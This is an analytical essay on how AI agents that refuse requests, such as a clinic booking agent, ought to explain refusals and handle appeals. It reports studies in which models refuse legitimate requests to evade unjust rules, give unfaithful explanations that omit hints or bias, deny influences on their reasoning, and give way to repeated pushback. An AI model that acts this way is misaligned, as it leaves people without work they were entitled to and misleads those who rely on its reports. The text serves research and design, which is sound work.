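Operators often want to keep their instructions private, and OpenAI gives an example of how a model can respect this. A shop tells its agent that only staff in the store can approve refunds, and that it should use empathetic language when it turns customers down. The shop lets the agent share the first instruction but not the second. The agent should therefore tell a customer who asks about refunds that it can't approve them but store staff can, without revealing the instruction about tone.

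In another example, an operator has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI counts an answer in kilometres without comment as a violation because it doesn't tell the user about the conflict. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres, so the rule in effect bans even a very small covert refusal.

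However, OpenAI's ban on quietly applying an instruction in a way that misleads the user exempts instructions explicitly marked as confidential. OpenAI also approves of a bot called Fred answering "I'm not sure" when a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, if the operator has told it to say so, though OpenAI warns operators that misleading people may break its usage policies. Under Askell and colleagues' rule, an operator can have Claude use another name and decline to reveal which model it is, but Claude shouldn't deny being Claude. This rule is better for Chidi, who can do something about an agent that won't answer but not about one that falsely claims not to know.

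OpenAI has since revised its specification twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its release notes describe new guidance on teenagers and false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but mention no change to the rules on explaining refusals or keeping instructions private. Askell and colleagues call their document, dated January 2026, a perpetual work in progress. Both documents set out intentions, and in March 2026 OpenAI described its specification as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go".

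These rules mainly cover requests that a model shouldn't fulfil for anyone. They don't require an agent to disclose the facts it relied on or to explain why someone else's claim won. A clinic that wants its agent to send Chidi the full notice will have to instruct the agent to include both.

### Blaming the request

In their August 2026 study of how 16 models refuse harmful requests, Li and colleagues recorded what reason, if any, the models gave for each refusal. In about 70% of refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful, improper or illegal. It cited a policy, meaning its own rules or guidelines, in 6% and claimed to be unable to do what was asked in 1%. It gave no reason in the other 23%.

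Li and colleagues distinguish policy reasons for refusing from ethical ones by where each places responsibility. A model that cites its guidelines places it on whoever wrote them, while a model that calls the request wrong places it on the person who asked. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, which fits OpenAI's remark that its older models usually refuse briefly and neutrally. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

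An assistant can often fairly blame the request when it refuses. One prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, and a model that cited its guidelines in reply would have been oddly evasive. But the vaccine researcher who asks about a pathogen may have done nothing wrong. The assistant can't tell him from a poisoner, so it refuses everyone who asks. If it tells him that it won't help people create weapons, it accuses him without evidence and gives a reason that isn't why it refused him.

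One way to find the assistant's real reason for refusing is to ask whether it would still have refused if it had known the request was innocent. If so, it refused because of a rule, and an honest assistant would mention that rule.

Critics could call the distinction artificial, because companies write such rules to prevent harm. Li and colleagues accept that the two kinds of ground overlap in practice. But an assistant can state the purpose of a rule without accusing anyone. It could tell the researcher, "This could help someone cause mass harm, and I can't check who is asking, so I don't give it to anybody." He may still think the rule is bad, but he knows what to argue against.

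Citing a policy can be evasive too, if "it's our policy" is all that anyone will say. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why the model won't help write erotica. The model should reply that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit it and may change. OpenAI considers it a violation for the model to argue that the ban is wise. This stops the model from inventing a moral case for what may be a commercial decision, but the user still doesn't learn the reason for the rule. The company would have to supply that reason, perhaps in a public document that the model can cite.

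The figures don't show how often models misstate their grounds. Every prompt was harmful, so many of the ethical explanations were probably apt. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, did the sorting, though it agreed with human coders about the ground in 72 of 77 test cases. The study also left out the 2% of requests that a safety filter blocked before the model could reply. Those users got an error message, which may not have made clear that their request had been refused.

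### Five grounds for silence

Sometimes an explanation would cause the harm the refusal was meant to prevent. If the assistant told the researcher exactly which step of his protocol it objected to, a poisoner could send the same protocol and learn which step matters. OpenAI notes that some of its detailed policies on dangerous information contain dangerous information. This risk justifies withholding the details, but the assistant can still say that it is refusing and name the general rule.

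In rare cases, even stating the general rule would reveal too much. British banks must report suspected money laundering, and an employee who tells the customer about a report can commit a crime. In *Shah v HSBC*, the bank delayed a customer's transfers and told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. He claimed losses of more than $300 million, but the High Court rejected his claim in 2012. A bank in this position acts under a statute, which also limits how long the authorities can hold up a payment. A clinic or a chatbot company that decided by itself to withhold its reasons would have no such authority or time limit.

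Other people's privacy is a good reason to keep Ben's referral from Chidi, but it doesn't affect what the clinic can tell Chidi about his own file. A gatekeeper's own privacy can also be a reason to withhold information. If the scientist is turning students away because she is ill, her agent can tell them that she isn't taking meetings this term. It doesn't have to mention the illness, but it shouldn't invent another reason, such as a conference.

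An operator's secrets are a weaker ground for withholding reasons. A company may fairly hide its methods from competitors, but most people who are refused aren't competitors and seldom need the details a competitor would want. The operator's motive for secrecy also matters. If a clinic hides the fact that it gives Friday slots to the patients whose insurers pay most, it does so because other patients would object, and those are the patients who most need to know. As the Austrian credit case showed, European law lets a regulator or court examine the secret and decide what the person may see.

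Organisations also worry that people will game any rule they publish. Suppose 12 of the clinic's patients are carers who can come only on Fridays, and the clinic announces that carers will get Friday slots first. Anyone can type that they are a carer, and if 24 other patients do so falsely, only a third of those claiming priority will be entitled to it. The clinic can publish the rule about urgency more safely, because Ada can't mark her own referral as urgent. It could make the carer rule safer to publish by asking for a letter that confirms the patient's role. Secrecy makes more sense when no such check is possible, for example when a bank looks for patterns of fraud that criminals could easily avoid.

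Some changes of behaviour also help the clinic. If Ada has her doctor update the referral, it will have better information than before.

The last of the usual excuses for withholding reasons is the expense of giving them, which is a weak excuse when software writes the notice. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described another drawback in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so someone who gives a reason commits to deciding other cases in the same way. If the clinic tells Ada that Ben got the slot because his referral was urgent, an urgent patient who loses a slot to a routine one next week can ask what has changed. Schauer thought that the reason-giver could override the commitment, but only with some justification.

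He therefore thought that decision-makers sometimes do well to give no reasons, because they can't foresee every case that a reason will cover and may regret having stated it. Juries, for example, usually give a verdict without explaining it. This is a fair point about new or difficult kinds of request, but a poor excuse for a clinic that fills the same slots every week, because patients can reasonably expect it to know how it chooses.

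An AI agent may also fail to keep the commitment it makes by giving a reason. A human receptionist who tells Ada that urgent patients go first will probably remember saying so, but an agent that starts every conversation afresh may give her one reason on Monday and act on a different one on Tuesday. Ada can rely on the commitment only if the clinic records the reasons its agent gives and holds later bookings to them.

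### A gist instead of silence

English courts have developed a compromise for cases in which the decision-maker can't, or needn't, disclose everything. In the 1990s, the Home Secretary refused Mohamed and Ali Al Fayed's applications for British citizenship without explanation, under a statute that didn't require him to give reasons. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Fayed* (1996), the Court of Appeal held by a majority that he still should have told them his concerns before deciding, so that they could respond. If disclosing those concerns would have harmed the public interest, he should have told them that he was withholding something, so that a court could consider whether he was entitled to.

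The stakes were much higher in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2009. The government suspected three men of involvement in terrorism and had put them under control orders, which confined them to their homes for much of the day. Much of the evidence was secret. Each man had a special advocate, a lawyer who could see the secret evidence but normally couldn't discuss the case with him after seeing it.

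The judges held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and documents secret. But if its case depended decisively on secret material and the man had heard only general assertions, the hearing was unfair, however strong the secret material looked. Lord Phillips's practical reason was that a judge who has heard only one side can rarely be confident that the other side has no answer. Lord Hoffmann accepted the result only because a European ruling required it. He thought the ruling was wrong and could seriously damage the country's defences against terrorism.

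The duty is weaker when less is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance brought a discrimination claim. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a gist of the secret evidence, partly because his liberty wasn't in question.

These cases suggest that the decision-maker should work out what the person would need to know in order to answer, and disclose that much in the gist. For Chidi, it is the sentence about his preference. For the researcher, it might be that his question falls under a rule about dangerous pathogens, so that he can reply that he works with a harmless laboratory strain. Neither needs a complete account. *Fayed* adds that the gist should come before the decision, while the slot is still free.

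### Is the stated reason the real one?

A notice can contain all five parts and still be false. The agent might tell Ada that it chose Ben because of his urgent referral, when it actually chose him because his message came last. Nobody can tell whether the stated reason is the real one by reading the explanation, since the agent would write much the same sentence in either case.

Researchers test for this by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the explanation mentions it. The clinic could do it in four steps:

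1. Give the agent 200 invented sets of three requests and record whom it books.
2. Run the same 200 sets again, with a different patient's message last.
3. Pick out the sets in which the booking changed.
4. Count how many of the new explanations mention the order of the messages.

If 40 bookings changed and ten explanations mentioned the order, the agent disclosed the influence 25% of the time. The clinic should also run some sets twice unchanged, because the agent's answers vary by chance. If eight in 200 bookings change in these repeats, chance probably explains about eight of the 40.

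Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail in an explanation isn't a sign of honesty.

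Karvonen and Marks found something similar in a task closer to gatekeeping. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), they had models screen job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the names. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview recommendation rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so an applicant who read it would have found only sensible remarks about experience and skills.

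Asking the model directly may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden extended the hint experiment by asking models whether anything unusual in the question had affected them. The models often denied using hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. So if Ada asks the agent whether it mattered that Ben wrote last, a "no" is weak evidence that it didn't.

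Other results are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that simple hints make models look worse than they are, because a model can use a simple hint without reasoning about it. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models' written reasoning nearly always showed those steps. This is reassuring about long calculations but not about the clinic, where the last message can sway an agent without any calculation.

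*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, tests whether seeing a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict how the model would decide a slightly different case. Across 18 recent models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's unaided guesses and perfect prediction. The explanations were therefore informative, but between 5% and 15% of them were badly misleading. If the same rates applied to a clinic that refuses 40 people a week, between two and six of them would get a badly misleading explanation.

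An agent could list every conceivable factor in each explanation and so pass the tests that look for a mention of the changed factor, but its explanations would not tell Ada which factors mattered. A clinic that uses such a test should therefore also check whether explanations mention factors that made no difference.

The clinic can avoid most of the problem by not letting the agent choose. A few lines of ordinary software can apply the rule "urgent first, then in order of request". The agent would talk to patients and read their referrals, the software would pick the patient, and the agent would pass on the reason the software recorded. The agent could still misread a referral, but the notice would show patients what it had read about them. A fixed rule doesn't work for the scientist's agent, which has to judge which of 200 students has the most interesting question. The scientist can only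 test the agent's explanations, or hope that its developer has trained it to give true ones.

### The smallest change that would have helped

Counterfactual explanations, which the EU court's press release on the Austrian credit case recommended, avoid describing how the agent reasoned. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In its simplest form, let x be the facts about a person and f(x) the decision they lead to. The explanation is the altered set of facts x′ that solves this problem:

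minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures the distance between the two sets of facts, and the formula gives the smallest change that would flip the decision. If a lender requires an income of £30,000 and an applicant earns £28,000, the smallest change is £2,000 more income. This remains true whoever else applies, as long as the lender keeps its rule.

It stops being true when people compete. Whether Chidi gets the slot depends on his own facts and on everyone else's, so the decision is really f(x, z), where z stands for the other requests. Suppose the clinic replaced its rule with a score for need, and gave the slot to the highest scorer. Ada scores 40, Chidi 55 and Ben 70. The smallest change that would have helped Chidi depends on who else happens to ask:

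| Other patients asking | Highest rival score | Extra points Chidi needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 70 | 16 |
| Ada only, because Ben cancels | 40 | None |
| Ada, Ben and a new patient who scores 90 | 90 | 36 |

Chidi is the same in every row. If the clinic told him on Monday that he needed 16 more points, he could gather evidence, gain 20 points and lose again on Friday to the new patient. The advice also fails if everyone gets it, because Ada and Chidi could both reach 71 and the clinic would still have one slot. And telling Chidi that he needed 71 points discloses information about Ben, since it reveals that the winner scored 70.

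Fonseca and colleagues simulated this kind of competition in *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023). Refused applicants in the simulation acted on advice about how to succeed, while new applicants kept arriving. The advice was reliable over time only under a few specific conditions.

Language models are also bad at identifying the smallest change to a case that would change their decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne and colleagues asked models to alter a case so that their own answer would change. The models usually made much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they tended to make one too small to change their answer. An agent that tells Ada "you would have got the slot if you had asked a day earlier" may therefore be wrong, so the clinic should rerun the booking with the earlier request date before letting the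 agent tell her this.

When people compete for appointments, the clinic can give more dependable advice by describing a person's position under the rule than by promising a result. "If your doctor marks your referral as urgent, you will go ahead of all routine patients" is true no matter who else is asking. So is a record of what has happened to other people. If routine patients who could come only on Fridays waited a median of five weeks last year, Chidi can use that figure to decide whether to wait or ring the hospital across town.

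## What makes a right to contest a refusal more than a formality?

In its notice, the clinic asks Chidi to reply if Friday is the only day he can come, and promises that a member of staff who can change bookings will answer by the next evening. However quickly he replies, this right to contest the refusal would be a formality if the member of staff checks only that the agent followed its instructions, or opens his message after the month's last Friday slot has gone.

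### Six steps

A challenge has to get through six steps, and any of them can fail:

1. Chidi learns of the refusal. He won't if the agent promises to watch for a Friday slot and never looks.
2. He understands it. "No slots available" wouldn't tell him that the agent had recorded Friday as a preference.
3. He puts his case. A reply form that offers only "rebook" and "cancel" gives him nowhere to do so.
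4. Someone able to change the result reviews it. A receptionist who can see the booking but not alter it can only sympathise.
5. He gets an answer with reasons. "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" could come from someone who never opened it.
6. He gets a remedy in time. An apology on Monday won't give him a scan on Friday.

Small failures add up across the six steps. If each step works for nine people in ten, and the failures are independent, only 53% get through all six. If each works for eight in ten, only 26% do, so a clinic with an excellent reviewer could still correct few of its mistakes.

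Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, sets out a similar sequence as an ideal, but notes that in practice organisations may deny responsibility, play down the harm, withhold information or delay. He also distinguishes an explanation, which gives the facts behind a decision, from a justification, which gives the norm that makes the decision acceptable. Chidi disputes a fact when he says that Friday isn't just a preference. He would dispute a norm if he argued that people with only one free day should go ahead of slightly urgent patients. A receptionist can correct the fact in a minute, but only whoever wrote the booking rule can settle a dispute about the norm, so the clinic needs a way to pass such disputes on to that person. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* likewise calls for remedies that fix rules as well as outcomes.

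People also need evidence to contest a refusal. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant who hears that her credit history is insufficient but can't check whether the lender assessed it correctly or treated similar applicants the same way. Like Huang and Grote, he would let people rerun a decision with altered facts. Chidi, for example, could enter "I can only come on Fridays" and see whether the answer changed.

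Stewart also compiled 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Of those that had ended, people with at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people with none won 1 of 11. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having some evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. He accepts that his figures don't show that access to evidence causes success. In six cases against online platforms, people had full evidence and still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability. Similarly, Chidi could prove that he is a carer and still gain no priority, because the clinic's rule gives carers none.

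### Four models of contestation

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right, based on due process, to contest AI decisions. This right would supplement the regulation of whole systems, which recent American proposals had favoured.

They classify ways of contesting a decision along two axes. One runs from detailed rules about how a challenge proceeds to a general standard that leaves the details open. The other runs from schemes that mainly provide a procedure to schemes that also create a substantive right, which tells the reviewer when the challenger ought to win. Four existing laws show the combinations:

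| | Mainly procedure | Substantive right as well |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US copyright takedowns: a host restores a removed post 10 to 14 working days after a valid counter-notice, unless the complainant sues | US credit card disputes: the law lists what counts as a billing error and sets deadlines for both sides |
| General standard | GDPR, Article 22: people may contest some automated decisions, but the article doesn't say how | EU "right to be forgotten": a search engine must remove outdated or irrelevant results about a person unless the public interest outweighs this |

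A general standard is easy to adapt but lets the organisation decide much of what it requires. The clinic could claim to meet such a standard by printing an email address at the bottom of its messages. Detailed rules would give Chidi a deadline to hold the clinic to, but he could go through every stage and still lose if no rule specifies which facts entitle him to a different answer.

The credit card scheme is the best model for the clinic because it settles both matters. It also protects customers while they wait, since the card issuer can't try to collect the disputed sum. The clinic can't copy that protection as easily, because holding Friday's slot for Chidi means keeping it from Ben.

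### What 21 people said they would need

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays for *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. Each read an invented letter in which their city accused them of illegal holiday letting and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750. The letter gave them six weeks to object by telephone. It also mentioned an AI system, modelled on one that Amsterdam had designed but not used.

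Every participant wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The researchers then showed them a list of scored factors, such as "street code +3.87", but this didn't satisfy them. One participant wanted to hear "the things I have actually missed". Participants who imagined they had never let their home saw a harder problem, because they would have to prove that something hadn't happened.

Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could handle unclear cases, and they doubted an AI reviewer could change the result. Many also wanted help from an independent person with legal and technical knowledge. Some wanted to meet other people the system had flagged, since several similar mistakes could reveal a fault that one person would never see. They agreed correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One thought city staff should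 challenge the system before sending anyone a letter.

People who knew little about AI mostly wanted to contest the result and the proof, while those who had worked on fairness in AI also wanted to contest how the developers had built the system. If the clinic waits for patients to identify faults in its agent, it will therefore hear mainly from experts.

The participants were reacting to a story, and only seven of the 21 knew little about AI. They also weren't competing with anyone, because a city can drop an accusation against one person without taking a slot from another. The study by Yurrita and colleagues therefore helps us work out what the clinic owes Chidi, but not what it owes Ben while it reconsiders.

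### Few people appeal, and many of them win

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that Americans can choose under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Nearly all require prior authorization for some care, which means that the insurer must approve the care in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the US health department's inspector general, looks at one kind of care, admission to a skilled nursing facility. Together they give these figures:

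| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

In 2024, Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals. They left about 3.6 million other denials unchallenged.

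The success rate for appealing a denial varies with the type of care. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers overturned on appeal 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures for only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. Appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine the first appeal more carefully. If so, outside review can also help people whose cases never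 reach the independent reviewer.

Online platforms in the EU handle challenges on a much larger scale under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Yet users appear to contest fewer than one decision in ten. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million moderation decisions by eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog that adds up the platforms' own reports, finds 45.3 million complaints with a known result in the same months, though the two counts cover different sets of services.

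A user can win a case at one of the Act's outside dispute bodies even though the body never saw the disputed content and can't make the platform comply. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, and users won 88% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). But in 72% of all the decisions, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Decisions took 65 days on average and don't bind the platforms, which still don't consistently report whether they have complied.

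### What a reversal rate leaves out

An insurer that loses four appeals in five hasn't necessarily made four wrong refusals in five. As in Eldridge's case, the true error rate also depends on the people who didn't appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 115 people appeal and 93 win, which are close to the Medicare Advantage proportions. Suppose also that every appeal gets the right result. The same figures could come from very different insurers:

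| Refusals that were wrong (of 1,000) | Share of wrongly refused people who appealed | Share of rightly refused people who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 2% |
| 400 | 23% | 4% |
| 800 | 12% | 11% |

In the top row, nearly everyone with a good case appeals, and the insurer is wrong 10% of the time. The 81% success rate of appeals matches the true error rate only when people appeal at about the same rate whether or not they have a good case, as in the bottom row. If nothing is known about the 885 people who didn't appeal, the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 93 to 978.

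People who were wrongly refused may be more likely to appeal, because they have grounds to. But they may also be too ill to appeal, or not know that the refusal was a mistake. HHS OIG concludes that the 95% success rate of appeals raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. That is fair, as long as the figure isn't read as the error rate for those denials.

Even among appeals, reversals don't count mistakes exactly. Some appeals succeed on new evidence, as Eldridge's case showed, and KFF mentions requests that may first have arrived without the necessary documents. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold a refusal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) notes that when outside bodies overturn decisions a platform had upheld, they reveal errors missing from the platform's own count of reversals.

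Reversal rates are also hard to compare between organisations. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", and finds that it ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the retailer SHEIN. But YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints, so its low rate may partly reflect weak complaints rather than careful decisions.

An organisation can estimate its error rate more accurately by checking a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed. If a reviewer examined 100 of the 885 and found 12 wrong, about 106 of the 885 would probably be wrong. Adding the 93 successful appeals gives an overall error rate of about 20%, though an estimate from a sample this small could be out by several percentage points.

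### Who should take the second look?

The quickest way to review a refusal is to have the same agent do it. If Chidi corrects a fact, the agent can rerun the booking in seconds, and nobody needs to wait for a member of staff. But the agent is a poor judge of whether it was wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing their earlier answer made models more confident in it and less willing to change it.

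A different model wouldn't be influenced by having given the earlier answer, but it may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the clinic's agent mistakes "I can only do Fridays" for a preference, a second model may well do the same, and the clinic would then have two opinions that only appear independent.

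A human reviewer can bring in knowledge that isn't in the file, but may simply accept what the system recommends, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

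The people judging hotel reviews in Buijsman's example made the opposite mistake by ignoring good advice, apparently because they had already chosen an answer. So it may matter whether reviewers decide before or after they see the agent's choice. A reviewer at the clinic could read the three requests and choose a patient before seeing whom the agent booked, then look more closely if the two choices differ. This takes longer than approving the agent's choice on a screen, but it produces a second opinion.

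Diakopoulos cites two further requirements from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman. A reviewer needs access to the reasons meant to justify the decision and the authority to act on them. A receptionist may have the authority to move a booking but not know why the agent ranked Chidi last, while an engineer may know why but have no authority over bookings.

People seem to value human involvement, although the earlier loan study found no evidence that oversight made decisions seem fairer. A follow-up study in Yurrita Semperena's *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025) found a positive effect, which depended on who made the decisions, what kind of model they used and where the data came from. She recommends thinking of human involvement as more than having a person make the final decision.

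The clinic could let the agent handle corrections of fact and send everything else to a person. This would probably take less than the ten hours a week that critics of these duties might fear. If 11.5% of the 40 patients refused each week appealed, as in Medicare Advantage, staff could spend 15 minutes on each of the four or five appeals, a little over an hour in total. But the workload is this small only because most people don't appeal. Once patients have AI agents that contest every refusal automatically, reviews will take the full ten hours, and the clinic will need a way to find the challenges that contain something new.

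### Arguing with the agent

Most people will start by telling the agent that it is wrong, not by filing a formal appeal, and some will keep telling it. Suppose the agent gives way to a baseless demand 5% of the time, independently of what happened before. A patient who asks 20 times then has a 64% chance of getting the slot, compared with 5% for one who asks once. A patient's own AI agent can ask 20 times without getting tired or embarrassed. Ben isn't in the conversation, so nobody reminds the agent how giving way would hurt him.

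Language models do give way when challenged. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers in 58% of cases. About three times as many changes led to a right answer as to a wrong one, but this doesn't show that the models could recognise a good argument. When a model's first answer was wrong, the challenge pointed it towards the right one, so simply giving way would have corrected its answer.

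In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it arrived as a reply in the conversation than when they judged both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning persuaded them more often even if its conclusion was wrong, and a casual objection could sway them more easily than a formal critique. Newer models may be steadier, but it still seems unwise to reallocate a slot during a chat with one patient. The agent could instead add Chidi's new facts to his request and have a fresh copy of the model, or the booking software, compare all the requests again, so that Ben's referral counts for as much as Chidi's however many messages Chidi has sent.

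A developer could remove the problem by training the agent never to change its mind, but then it would give nobody a hearing. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, show how a model can discuss someone's reasons without acting on them. They tested 18 configurations of language models with invented requests for help evading rules that didn't deserve obedience. Some rules were unjust or absurd, some came from a body with no authority to make them, and others warranted an exception. For example, a user might want to evade a housing policy that discriminated against families.

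The models refused 75.4% of these requests, and 59.6% of those where the help required no independently dangerous knowledge. Yet in 57.5% of all the cases about such rules, they engaged with what was wrong with the rule. That figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the AI judge that sorted the cases credited the models with engagement too readily.

The study doesn't directly test whether people can contest an AI's own refusal, because each user sent one message asking for help breaking someone else's rule. Pattison and colleagues also counted a response as a refusal if the model only suggested a lawful alternative, such as a complaint, which is sometimes what a careful adviser would do. But if the clinic's agent responded similarly, Chidi would get a thoughtful conversation about the difficulties of caring for a parent, and his appointment would still be on Tuesday.

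Making models more willing to help wouldn't be enough, because they should also respond differently when a rule is fair. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to get round fair ones.

An assistant is sometimes right to keep refusing whatever the user argues. If it can't tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, for example, no argument in the conversation should persuade it to provide a dangerous method. It should then tell the researcher that nothing he writes there will change the answer, and where he can object to the rule itself. Otherwise he may spend an afternoon improving an argument that nobody with the power to change the rule will read.

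### What Chidi's appeal owes Ben

When Chidi replies to the notice, Ben already has the slot and may have arranged a day off work and a lift to the clinic. Whether the appeal puts any of this at risk depends on what Chidi is disputing.

If Chidi shows only that the agent mistook his need for a preference, the clinic has no reason to contact Ben, because its rule puts urgent patients first and Chidi's referral is still routine. The clinic should correct the record, stop offering Chidi Tuesdays and give him a free Friday slot when his turn comes.

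If Chidi persuades the manager that the rule treats carers unfairly, the clinic should change it for later bookings. But Ben should keep his slot, because he got it under the rule the clinic had published at the time. Chidi gets less than he asked for, though the new rule may help him next week.

A mistake about Ben is hard to contest. His GP surgery may have marked a routine scan as urgent, but Chidi and Ada can't point this out because they can't see his referral. A reviewer who opens only the appealing patient's file won't find the mistake either. The reviewer should therefore also check the file of the patient who got the slot, at least when the refused patient would otherwise have got it.

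If the urgent mark looks wrong, the clinic owes Ben a procedure of his own before it moves him. It should tell him that it is reconsidering the booking because his referral may contain a mistake, and give him or his surgery a chance to answer. The surgery might reply that the mark was right and the rest of the letter was out of date. Ben doesn't need to know who appealed or anything about Chidi's family. The copyright scheme in Kaminski and Urban's comparison similarly lets the person whose post was taken down reply to the complaint.

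The clinic also shouldn't assume that a successful appeal means taking Ben's slot. He did nothing wrong, and he may have relied on the booking in ways that are hard to undo. If the scanner can run for an extra half-hour, or the clinic keeps a few slots in reserve, it can correct its mistake without moving him. If neither is possible and someone else's need is much greater, the clinic may have to move him, and should then offer him the next suitable slot.

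As the Ashbacker ruling suggests, most of this is easier if the challenge comes before Ben relies on the booking. On Monday the agent could tell him that the slot is his unless the clinic finds a mistake by noon on Wednesday, and give Ada and Chidi until then to object. If nobody objected, Ben would keep the slot, so it wouldn't go to waste. The clinic would have to exempt patients who need a scan that afternoon.

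A rule that favours whoever complains can harm people who take no part in the complaint. About 1,100 of Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions concerned posts that a platform had left up and someone else wanted removed. Because the platform hadn't supplied the post, the centre found for the person complaining and against whoever had written it. Those decisions weren't binding. If the clinic adopted the same rule and made it binding, Chidi would win whenever staff missed the deadline for answering him. Ben would then lose his scan, even if they missed it only because a receptionist was off sick.

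## Must an agent treat like requests alike?

Dina and Chidi each look after a disabled parent from Monday to Thursday. Suppose both have routine referrals and write to the clinic on the same morning to say they can only come on a Friday. The agent offers Dina a Friday slot next month and Chidi a Tuesday. If Chidi hears about this, he will probably object both to the Tuesday slot and to being treated differently from Dina.

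An agent can be inconsistent, meaning that it treats like requests differently, in several ways:

- Over time: it grants a request in March and refuses the same request in April, although nothing relevant has changed.
- Between people: it gives Dina and Chidi different answers although their needs are the same.
- Between wordings: it reads "I can only do Fridays" as a need and "Friday's the only day for me" as a preference.
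- Between copies of a model: two patients write at the same moment, a separate copy of the model answers each of them, and the copies disagree.

### Which differences matter

No two requests are exactly alike, so nobody can tell whether an agent is consistent without deciding which differences matter. Under the clinic's rule, urgency and order of request matter. If Dina wrote at 9:02 and Chidi at 9:05, the agent followed the rule. Their names, spelling and politeness shouldn't matter under any rule a clinic could defend.

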